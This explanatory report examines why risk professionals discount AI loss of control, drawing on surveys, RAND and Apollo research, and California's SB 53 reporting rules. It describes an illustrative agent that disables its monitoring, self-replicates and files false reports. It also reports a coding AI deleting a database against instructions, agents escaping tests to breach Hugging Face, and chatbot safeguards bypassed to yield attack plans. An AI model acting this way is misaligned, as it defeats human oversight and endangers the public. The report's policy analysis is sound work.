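# Why Risk Professionals Often Discount AI Loss of Control

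## What loss of control means and how risk professionals judge dangers

AI loss of control is a possible disaster in which people can no longer restrain an artificial intelligence system that acts by itself. Some AI researchers think it could end in human extinction, while others think it will never happen. Emergency managers, cybersecurity specialists and insurers judge dangers for a living, and many of them seem to give this one little weight. The gap between them and the worried researchers comes partly from disagreement about AI, partly from how these professions measure any risk, and partly from mere differences in vocabulary.

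### What counts as loss of control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic" results. The definition covers only general-purpose systems, meaning those that can do many kinds of work, like the models behind chatbots. Because the results need only be "potentially" catastrophic, an incident can qualify before it has hurt anybody.

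Suppose a power company tells an AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one) to cut its computing costs. Monitoring software slows the agent down, so the agent disables it, copies itself to rented servers and sends the operators false reports. The operators find out and shut down the original, but the copies keep running. This is loss of control, even if there has been no power cut so far.

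In misuse, by contrast, a person deliberately causes harm with an AI system's help. For example, a gang might have a chatbot write a program that locks a hospital's files, then demand a ransom. The chatbot did what its users asked. The two categories can overlap, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* allows for loss of control that follows from a human decision to release a highly autonomous system. If the person who releases it means harm, the event starts as misuse and becomes loss of control once that person cannot call the system back.

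Like loss of control, an ordinary malfunction involves no ill will, but people can stop it. If a clinic's booking assistant misreads a date format and cancels 300 appointments, staff can switch it off and ring the patients the same day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review supported by more than 30 countries and international organisations, separates such failures from loss of control because loss of control would require far more capable systems that used their abilities to undermine oversight. The report names three conditions for loss of control: the system has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the chance to do so. In February 2026, the report concluded that existing systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but at levels too low to cause loss of control.

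The same review nonetheless classes both kinds of event as malfunctions, alongside its other two categories, misuse and systemic risks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, repeated those three categories for its readers. A security manager who reads about loss of control there, a few pages after invented legal citations and misread images, could understandably mistake it for another kind of bug.

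Extinction is the most extreme outcome of losing control of AI. For example, AI systems that run most of the world's factories and laboratories could pursue a goal that people obstruct, and release a disease that kills everyone. Most of the scenarios that researchers have worked out in detail are much less severe. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for a rough estimate of cost. Four of the 12 ended in extinction. The other eight ended in harms familiar to risk professionals, including damaged infrastructure, pandemics, a war and economic disruption. The least costly scenario came to about $30 billion, roughly twenty times the loss that Stix and colleagues take as the threshold for a national-level event in the United States. Twelve imagined events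 are too few to generalise from, but they show that a person can take loss of control seriously without expecting human extinction. Even a permanent loss of control need not kill everyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes futures in which people survive on the margins.

Some organizations define loss of control differently from RAND. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires only that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues applied both definitions to a real case, in which a coding AI wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The case meets the European definition but not the report's, because people regained control easily. Whether it meets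 RAND's is debatable, and most people would call the event a malfunction.

The phrase also has older meanings in the safety professions. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" can mean unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity, an aircraft's departure from its flightpath in aviation, and a missing radioactive source in nuclear regulation. So a security officer who hears it may picture something quite routine.

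Loss of control can be active, where an AI system works against human oversight, or passive, where people hand over so many decisions to such opaque systems that they can no longer intervene. The warning signs that Somani and colleagues list (deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication) belong to the active kind. Loss of control also differs from misalignment, in which a system pursues objectives its developers did not intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that sufficient safeguards might keep even a misaligned system under control.

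### Three professions and what they decide

An emergency manager decides what a community prepares for and who does what in an emergency. That includes deciding whether to order an evacuation, where to open shelters and which neighbouring county to ask for equipment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Emergency Management Directors*, counted about 13,200 directors in 2024, 57% of them in local government and 15% in state government. They answer to the governments that employ them and must report on how they spend federal grants. Budgets are so tight that some counties give the job to the fire chief or the police chief. The relevant period for judging risks is a few years. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which introduces the country's public list of serious emergencies, uses a five-year window for accidents and natural hazards.

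A cybersecurity specialist decides which weaknesses in an organisation's computers to repair first, who may have access to what, and whether an odd log entry comes from an intruder or a misconfigured printer. Specialists think hours ahead during an attack, and otherwise seldom look much past the next budget or two. The UK government assesses malicious risks, including cyberattacks, over two years because hostile threats change faster than risks such as floods. Specialists answer to their employer's executives and, in regulated industries, to auditors and regulators as well. They tend to face the hardest questions after a breach, when they may have to explain why a known weakness had not been repaired.

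An insurer decides whether to take on another party's risk, at what price and with what exclusions. Many commercial policies run for a year, after which the insurer can raise the price or withdraw, although some claims arrive much later. The insurer answers to its owners for losses and to regulators for its ability to pay claims. Insurers like a long record of past claims, and AI loss of control lacks one, which is one reason to doubt that it is insurable. Insurers can still price a risk with a thin record, however. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

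### The common tools

All three professions rely in some form on multiplying the probability of an event by its consequence. The result is the expected loss, which is the average loss per year over a very long period.

An estimate of the probability usually starts from a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in comparable past cases. If a river has flooded a town twice in 200 years, the base rate is one flood in 100 years. The comparable cases are called the reference class, and somebody has to choose them. A planner who looks instead at rivers with new housing upstream may get a base rate of one flood in 40 years from equally good records. A prior is the estimate a person holds before looking at the particulars, such as this winter's rainfall. Someone with a very low prior needs stronger evidence to become worried than someone with a higher prior does.

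Historical records are less useful when an opponent chooses the time and place of an attack. Security specialists therefore build a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and where the system is weak. British planners use similar factors to estimate a percentage likelihood. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, from the 2023 edition of the register, they weigh malicious actors' intent and capability and their targets' vulnerability, then can compare the result with the likelihood of a storm. Loss of control is hard to assess with either historical records or threat models because it has no long record and could happen without a human attacker intending it.

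The multiplication can overturn a ranking by likelihood. Here are two events with invented numbers:

| Event | Chance in a given year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 | about 4.9% |
| Rare catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | about 0.05% |

A list in order of likelihood puts the catastrophe last. By expected deaths it is a hundred times worse than the flood.

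Competent planners weigh impact as well as likelihood. The British register uses a grid that scores each risk from 1 to 5 on both, and it includes a national power outage, an unlikely event with catastrophic effects. But the grid understates the difference between the two invented events. The flood would score 3 for likelihood and the catastrophe 1, the score for anything below 0.2%. An event a thousand times rarer than the catastrophe would also score 1. Impact scores stop at 5, so a disaster that killed a million people would score the same as a much smaller one that already counts as catastrophic.

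Planners also work from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of each risk after excluding "highly unlikely extremes". This is sensible for floods, since it stops a town from spending its whole budget on preparing for a very unlikely deluge. But when almost all of a risk's expected harm lies in the extremes, this method leaves most of that harm out of the assessment.

Multiplying probability by consequence has a serious weakness, because nobody has the records to show that an event happens once in 10,000 years. If the true figure is once in a million years, the catastrophe causes one expected death a year, the same as the flood. If it is once in 100 million, the flood causes a hundred times as many expected deaths. When the consequence is huge, the result depends on a tiny probability that nobody can check, so a planner can reasonably distrust calculations of this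 kind.

There is no agreed probability of loss of control. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, in AI systems available up to mid-2025. They concluded that the evidence, which came largely from artificial test settings, makes loss of control "weakly plausible". They say explicitly that this phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, but a professional who expects a percentage could easily take it to mean "unlikely". They add that loss of control may seem to have less evidence behind it than dangers with simpler causes, even where the underlying danger is comparable.

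### Three reasons to give a risk little weight

In this report, discounting a risk means giving it little weight. The most obvious reason to do so is believing that the event is improbable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts who find catastrophic loss of control implausible argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Evidence can count for or against either argument.

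Other people accept that the risk is real but regard it as someone else's job. For example, in February 2026 the British Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the minister who replied, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the existing register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In this scheme, chronic risks do harm gradually, as climate change does, while acute risks are sudden events such as fires and may need an emergency response. The guide to the July 2026 edition still lists AI among the chronic risks.

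The minister's answer is not dismissive. Governments have to divide the work, and the British method makes a department or other public body responsible for each risk. But an AI agent copying itself across rented servers would be a sudden event, and someone would have to respond that week. It is also unclear whether departments mean the same thing by "loss of control". The science department was asked how it defines AI loss of control and whether other departments share its definition. In another answer headed *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, a minister there, wrote that many experts take the possibility seriously and described the research the government funds, but he gave no definition.

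A third attitude is to be alarmed by loss of control, and even think it quite likely, but leave it out of every plan because there seems to be nothing to do about it. A county emergency director can stockpile water and rehearse an evacuation. It is much less obvious what she should buy to prepare for an AI system that has evaded its developers, particularly when RAND's researchers think containment depends on technical advances. A list of useful measures might persuade her to plan for the event, but better evidence that it is likely will not, and may make her feel more helpless.

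A manager who leaves loss of control off a list of top concerns may think it improbable, think another agency is handling it, or see no use in listing it. Some managers will never have considered the question. A survey that collects only rankings cannot show which of these explanations applies.

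## How common the discounting is

The big annual surveys of the risk industry rank AI as a whole, so they can't show whether risk professionals discount loss of control. Testing that would require describing the event to emergency managers, security staff and insurers and asking how likely they think it is. A 2026 survey asked American national security officials that question, and they gave probabilities too high to count as dismissive.

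### What American officials expect

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They report the answers to more than 70 questions in *AI and the Future of National Security*. They asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of those who answered said 10% or more.

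These officials disagreed widely. Roughly a quarter answered 15% or less, and another quarter answered 75% or more. Answers clustered towards the two ends, so few were near the median.

It is also not quite clear what they were estimating. The report describes the event as AI operating outside human control. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds "with no way to regain it". An agent that copied itself to rented servers would meet the first description immediately, but would meet the second only if nobody could ever stop the copies. A sensible person might consider the first event much more likely.

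Some of the publicity overstates the result. The press release presents the median probability, 33%, as the share of respondents who expected the event. Mauro (2026) records in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that, at the launch, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but a median of one in three does not support that description.

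The officials gave much lower figures for catastrophe. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused disaster that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, even though this question covered a longer period. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many of them apparently think people could lose control of AI without a disaster on that scale.

Another much-quoted figure is that 61% judged the risk of catastrophe to be at or above the highest level they would accept. That is 61% of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, or about 34 of the 111. Many of the others had no settled view, and 24% of those asked for an acceptable level said they were too uncertain to name one.

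The same officials also ranked threats to national security, and loss of control looks much less prominent in those rankings. Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, was in the top three for 72% of them, and automated disinformation for 51%. The top three for 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems, which is close to the passive form of loss of control. An official can evidently think loss of control quite likely and still rank other threats above it, so someone who saw only the rankings might have concluded that most of this group discounted it.

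### Who chose to answer

These officials are not typical risk professionals. The Institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, followed up on other people whom participants suggested, and offered $150 for completing the survey. Of the participants, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably over-represents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

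The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the work, published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. But the Forecasting Research Institute also advised on the questions and supplied two of the authors. In that institute's earlier tournament, skilled forecasters gave much lower odds of AI catastrophe than AI specialists did.

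Self-selection probably raised the figures, but it can't fully explain them. Even if all 239 invited people who did not complete the survey would have answered below 10%, the 97 or so who said 10% or more would still be 28% of everyone invited. This shows that a good number of experienced security officials take loss of control seriously, though it is weak evidence about officials in general because the invitations went to an unusual group.

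The survey also closed just before OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Tkeshelashvili expects that this and similar incidents that summer would have affected the answers. The figures are best read as a baseline from before those incidents.

The report's list of fields of expertise includes cybersecurity but not emergency management or insurance. Forty-two people answered an optional set of questions about cybersecurity. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as mostly cybersecurity experts, although only 16% of the respondents with government experience listed that field, so some of the 42 must have come from elsewhere.

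One of these questions comes close to the subject. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents to imagine an AI system that had gone beyond its assigned role in cyberspace, and to rate their confidence that its operators could rein it in. Nobody was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on implementation. A security specialist would say the same about most defences, so that last answer is less evasive than it sounds, but it does not suggest that the group takes containment for granted.

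These 42 people ranked attackers first among the main challenges from AI-driven threats. Seventy percent put attacks too fast for defenders in their top three, and 68% included the lower barrier to entry for unskilled attackers. The little evidence available suggests that security specialists doubt they could regain control of an AI system, but worry more about people who misuse one.

### Where AI ranks in the industry's own surveys

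Three larger surveys reach people closer to insurance and corporate risk. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers global dangers. The German insurer Allianz (2026) asks risk management experts about threats to companies. The French insurer AXA asks experts and the public about risks to society, and its polling partner Ipsos published the latest results in the *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026).

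| Survey | Experts who answered | Name of the AI category | Period | Rank of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, January 2026 | over 1,300 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 2026 | 8th |
| | | | next two years | 30th of 33 |
| | | | next ten years | 5th |
| Allianz, January 2026 | 3,338 | Artificial intelligence | year ahead | 2nd, up from 10th |
| Ipsos for AXA, October 2026 | thousands | AI and Big Data | five to ten years | 1st, up from 4th |

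The period given for AXA comes from the 2024 edition of its survey, as described in Claims Journal's *Climate, Geopolitical Conflict and Cyber Risks Top Concerns in Latest AXA Survey* (2024).

None of these surveys ranks autonomous failure separately. A respondent who fears that an AI system will escape its developers has to choose the same category as one who fears a lawsuit over a biased hiring tool. AXA's category is even broader because it also includes big data.

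Allianz lists implementation challenges, liability exposures and misinformation as examples beside its category. The closest it comes to loss of control is among the operational risks its respondents raised, which include "failed or misaligned systems" and errors that cascade through automated workflows. Companies are also drawing up contingency plans for AI failures, including the need to return quickly to an earlier version of the software. Such a rollback is a good response to a malfunction, but it assumes that the company still controls the system.

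In the World Economic Forum's three rankings, AI falls from 8th to 30th and then climbs to 5th, partly because the questions differ. For 2026, respondents each picked a single top risk, and the 4% who picked AI were enough to put it 8th. For the later periods, the ranks come from severity scores. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see AI risks as still relatively distant over two years, or as part of other risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. Someone who expects AI to help start a war might reasonably give the high score to war, which would lower AI's rank even though that person had not dismissed AI.

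AXA's survey is the closest of the three to a poll of insurers. AXA (2025) describes the experts surveyed for the previous edition as insurance specialists who work for the company or belong to its professional networks. In 2026 the survey's experts ranked AI above climate change for the first time. Of those who ranked AI among their top risks, only 9% thought public authorities were well prepared for it, and in Europe only 3% did.

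People in the insurance industry are more worried about AI than their loss records alone would suggest. Allianz's *AI Risk* reports that confirmed AI losses remain few and that, on claims data alone, AI would not yet rank among the most significant causes of loss. Insurers' customers, though, are asking about ordinary losses. *AI tops AXA's risk ranking* (Rosanes, 2026) sets AXA's result beside reports that policyholders want to know whether their existing cover extends to losses from generative AI, which produces text and images.

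Rankings also follow the news. In Allianz's survey, AI ranked between 10th and 14th every year from 2021 to 2025, then jumped to 2nd. For its 2026 report, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries and found a sharp rise in concern about AI and other frontier technologies. It also found that, six years after Covid-19, biological risks and new pandemics had fallen more in perceived importance than any other risk. The actual chance of another pandemic has not dropped sharply since then. AI's rise is evidence that risk professionals are paying attention to it, but poor evidence of how likely they think any particular AI disaster is.

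### AI experts who see a tool and AI experts who see an agent

Low concern may come less from professional habits than from never having encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined this among AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied, coincidentally the same number as in the officials' survey. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

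Field found two clusters of beliefs. The first is that AI is a controllable tool, that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The second is that AI is an uncontrollable agent and that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The clusters are tendencies and don't divide respondents into two separate groups, since Field linked any two beliefs whose correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

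Many respondents held views from both sides. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that a danger merits research and also that its loudest advocates exaggerate it. A survey with only one of the two questions would misclassify that person.

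Familiarity with safety research was low. One of its central ideas is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. In Field's results table, 63% had at most heard of the term. The abstract gives a conflicting figure, that only 21% had heard of it. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the basic question of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

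The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with these ideas. Field concludes that the concepts should be explained better, but the lack of concern may instead cause the unfamiliarity, since people seldom read up on a worry they find silly. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the handful of safety researchers averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Most of these safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The response rate was 10%, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for AI experts in general.

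Field's respondents were AI experts, so the results apply to risk professionals only by analogy. If most people who publish on machine learning barely know the main arguments about loss of control, it would be no surprise if a flood planner or a marine underwriter had never heard them. Nearly all the officials in the 2026 survey had worked on AI policy, and most gave loss of control a substantial probability, which is consistent with a link between familiarity and concern. But they had also chosen to answer a long survey about AI, so their answers don't show that familiarity made them worry.

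### What can be said about each profession

The evidence suggests that risk professionals tend to prioritize other AI dangers over loss of control, and that the surveys they answer seldom mention it. The evidence does not establish that risk professionals in general think loss of control is improbable.

It is fairly well established that insurers do not discount AI as a whole. Whether they discount loss of control is unknown, because AXA's experts had no way to express a view on it. An insurer who ranks AI first may be thinking only of faulty chatbots and copyright claims, and giving loss of control no weight.

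Cybersecurity specialists seem to worry more about human attackers than about AI loss of control, but this finding is tentative because it comes from 42 self-selected people, not all of them specialists. These people had doubts about regaining control, which suggests they aren't certain that ordinary defences will hold.

In their written comments, several of the national security officials pointed out that there is no framework for acting on a warning sign, which lends some support to the feeling that nothing can be done. But they treated the lack of a framework as a problem to fix, and large majorities of the full sample rated emergency preparedness as an effective way to reduce catastrophic AI risks.

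Less is known about emergency managers than about other risk professionals. The best evidence that they leave loss of control to someone else is the British minister's answer about the separate AI risk register. That answer does not show how likely county emergency directors think loss of control is, or whether anyone has asked them.

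## The emergency manager's view: prepare for consequences, whatever the cause

Emergency managers mostly practise all-hazards planning, which means preparing for the consequences that many kinds of disaster share instead of for each cause separately. They may therefore have prepared for much of the damage that AI loss of control could do, even if they have never written a plan for it. If an AI system blacked out a city, for example, a hospital would need the same generator fuel as after an ice storm.

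### How all-hazards planning works

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency has long taught a version of this method. In a hypothetical county, a planner starts by listing what could go wrong, such as floods, ice storms, an earthquake, a chemical spill or a cyberattack on the power grid. She then judges how likely each event is and how much harm it would do, using old records where she has them and specialists' opinions where she doesn't.

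Next she works out what people would lack. Suppose a bad ice storm would cut the power for three days and leave 5,000 residents without running water. At four litres a day each, they would need 60,000 litres of drinking water. The hospital would have to run its generators for 72 hours but stores only enough fuel for 30. The county would also need radios that work when the mobile phone masts fail, and somewhere to treat patients when the wards are full, which planners call medical surge capacity. When she does the same sums for the earthquake and the cyberattack, most of these items come up again, and she buys those first.

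The county then holds exercises, in which officials might talk through a blackout around a table or switch a real building to its generator. They may find that one fuel company has promised its only tanker to three hospitals. Someone then signs a second contract, and officials test it in the next exercise.

The planner never needed to know what would cause the blackout. The generators she bought for ice storms will also run after an event nobody listed, so she can be quite sceptical about predictions of AI disaster and still be partly ready for one. For example, in a press release from the Governor of California (2026), the director of the state's Office of Emergency Services describes cyberattacks in terms of the water, power, transport and emergency communications that people would lose.

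Emergency managers also have a historical reason to distrust plans for a single cause. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government spent much of its preparedness money on preparing for terrorism. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans four years later, many emergency managers thought the country had neglected ordinary disasters. A county that paid for an AI plan would take the money from something else, and the plan might be out of date before anyone approved it.

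This argument is strong because most of the loss-of-control scenarios that Apollo Research worked out in detail ended in harms planners already know. Water, fuel and hospital beds would save lives in many of these scenarios, even if planners had never heard of AI agents.

### Mandate and money

Voters and local officials judge a county's emergency director on what happens inside the county, where she has plenty to do. Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), written for the Markle Foundation's AIDE programme, puts the number of billion-dollar disasters in the United States at roughly six a year in the first decade of this century and about 24 a year between 2020 and 2024. Most emergency management money has historically gone to response rather than preparedness, even though preparedness may save money later.

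AI loss of control is a weak candidate for that smaller share. A county director can't make it less likely, and she couldn't cope with a severe case alone. If the river floods after she has spent her time on AI, she will have to explain that decision. It is sensible for her to set AI aside, but if every county director does the same, local government does nothing specific about the risk and the work falls to national governments.

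National governments may divide it up again, as Britain has done by keeping loss-of-control scenarios in the science department's own register. An all-hazards planner could reply that the public National Risk Register already includes a national power outage, so the consequences are covered whichever register lists the cause. That works for deciding how much fuel to store, but less well for estimating how likely an outage is. If the science department concluded that AI had doubled the chance of a national outage, someone would have to update the likelihood in the National Risk Register, and it isn't clear that this is anyone's job.

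### What the profession discusses when it discusses AI

Emergency managers often discuss AI, but mostly as a product to buy. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study commissioned by the Markle Foundation, counted 1,179 potentially useful AI products from 717 companies. About half were built for emergency management or had a documented use in it, and more than 40% were general-purpose products. The largest group helped with response, for example by monitoring hazards, assessing damage or supporting evacuations.

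Between December 2025 and March 2026, Aspen Digital also held workshops with dozens of emergency managers, officials, researchers and others. Participants identified 40 uses for AI. The most popular was situational awareness, or knowing what is happening during a disaster, which they favoured about twice as often as planning. Some described colleagues who used personal chatbot accounts because their agency had given no clear guidance.

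Workshop participants worried about accuracy, privacy, security, overreliance and AI weakening the judgement the field depends on. Aspen Digital describes these concerns as a sign of professional discipline, which seems fair. They all concern a tool that might not work well, rather than a system that works against its users. But the workshops asked where AI could help emergency managers, so participants had little reason to bring up loss of control. The fact that they didn't mention it is almost no evidence of how likely they think it is.

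Emergency managers also hear about people who use AI to plan attacks. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In November, the office reported that two of the chatbots had produced information for a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. The chatbots' safeguards activated every time, but the investigators got round them with common techniques. The information was not new, but each chatbot assembled it in less than 12 hours instead of weeks or months.

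Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, would hold one of her first hearings on AI risks. The same day, Carey (2026) wrote in the trade press for ambulance crews that the findings raised preparedness questions for first responders. The watchdog's tests provide good evidence about misuse but none about loss of control. They also fit easily into all-hazards planning, since a vehicle bomb injures people in the same way whether or not its maker used a chatbot.

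The October bulletin of the International Association of Emergency Managers (IAEM, 2026) highlighted nine session topics for its annual conference that November, including tsunami evacuation, rural resilience, volunteer programmes and behavioural science. None of the nine was AI. They were only a selection from a larger programme, and organisers usually settle such programmes months ahead, so the list may predate the AI incidents of summer 2026.

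### The case for resilience

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson's (2026) paper for RAND, comes closest to a full defence of the all-hazards approach to AI. Jackson starts from the work of sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied complex systems with tightly linked parts. In such systems, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresees, and they spread before anyone has time to step in. Perrow concluded that some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are, and called them "normal accidents". Jackson expects normal AI accidents too, because companies are adding fast and unpredictable agents to systems that were already complex.

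Much of the debate about AI concerns either extraordinary abundance or human extinction. Jackson thinks the many futures in between deserve more attention. In these futures, AI brings large benefits, but repeated AI incidents reduce them. For example, 200 incidents costing $50 million each would total $10 billion, though none would be a national catastrophe. A country that adopts AI later but recovers quickly from such incidents could end up better off than one that adopted it first. Households, companies and local governments can all help a country recover quickly, just as they contributed to civil defence and to preparations for terrorism after 2001.

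Jackson includes severe cases, such as AI systems that disrupt infrastructure to secure more power for themselves, and argues that resilience becomes more important as incidents become more serious and spread further. This advice is useful to a county under almost any view of AI. It is less useful to somebody worried about permanent loss of control, because resilience is the ability to recover, and recovery is impossible in the worst scenarios.

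### Where an AI system would differ from a storm

All-hazards planning carries over to AI only if an AI disaster behaves enough like the disasters that planners know. A flood doesn't adapt to the defences engineers build, but an AI system that resisted human control might well do so. If engineers cut off one control centre, it could turn to another. Emergency managers have some experience of hazards that react, since police at a bombing look for a second device meant for the rescuers. But police can arrest a bomber, whereas an AI system could be copied onto a thousand servers overnight. This difficulty applies to active loss of control, in which the system resists. Where people have passively handed too much over to AI systems, the more likely problem is that nobody remembers how to run the waterworks by hand.

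Planners also assume that the event will end. Once an ice storm has passed, a repaired power line generally stays repaired. If copies of an AI system survived, they could cause another outage the following week, and 72 hours of fuel will not cover an outage every week. The nearest familiar example is Covid-19, which lasted for years and came in waves. Health services kept going under great strain, which suggests that this kind of planning is still useful in a long emergency, even if it is stretched.

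Getting help from outside is a more serious problem. A neighbouring county can lend its generators when it still has power. If both counties use the same software and it fails everywhere at once, both need their generators on the same day. Something like this happened in spring 2020, when hospitals in many countries were trying to buy the same ventilators and masks. A widely used AI system could cause this kind of shortage even if it weren't hostile or especially clever.

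People have to be able to trust what they hear. Planners buy backup radios in case the telephones fail, but it is harder to prepare for working telephones that carry a convincing imitation of the sheriff ordering everyone to the wrong shelter. It would help for emergency services to agree on code words and call back on known numbers. The new AI products could make matters worse, however. Jensen and colleagues found that most of them require continuous internet connectivity, and that one in five depends on another product to function. An agency that relied on them might lose them in an emergency, when it needed them most.

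The water and fuel are still useful, but the cause of a blackout matters more as the days go by. Repair crews can end an outage caused by an ice storm, but if an AI system caused it, someone also has to find the system and stop it. No county's emergency staff can do that, and RAND's work on loss-of-control preparedness treats it as largely a technical problem. At the very least, emergency managers need the developer to tell them what is going on.

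### How California's emergency office came to receive AI incident reports

California has made that a legal duty, within narrow limits, through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. One explainer, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, says the law "suddenly makes Cal OES an important governing body for frontier AI". Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes.

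The law applies to frontier developers, which train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

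Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or removes them without permission, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour

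| What the law requires | Who must do it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Any frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES |
| Notice of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Any frontier developer | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments for models in internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES |
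| Anonymised summary of incidents | Cal OES | Every year from 1 January 2027 | Legislature and governor |

Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center hosts a portal where members of the public can also report incidents. The choice of host suggests the state regards these reports mainly as a cybersecurity matter. A report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The news organisation CalMatters pointed out that the anonymised summaries won't tell the public which models were involved. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

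The injury requirement greatly limits what Cal OES will learn. The power company's AI agent from the start of this report disabled its monitoring and copied itself to rented servers. That was loss of control, but the third category would not cover it because nobody was hurt. The fourth probably would not either, because the agent deceived the power company, not the agent's developer. River managers put gauges upstream so that they learn about high water before it reaches houses, but California's law mostly requires a report on loss of control only after somebody has been hurt. Legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that caused harm, in order to meet opponents' objections.

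In December 2025, CalMatters described an operator losing control of an AI system as "largely considered hypothetical". The following July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar breakouts.

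None of these incidents triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. So in the law's first year, the state's best-known loss-of-control incident fell outside the system for reporting such incidents. The first annual summary, due in January 2027, should give a better idea of what Cal OES received.

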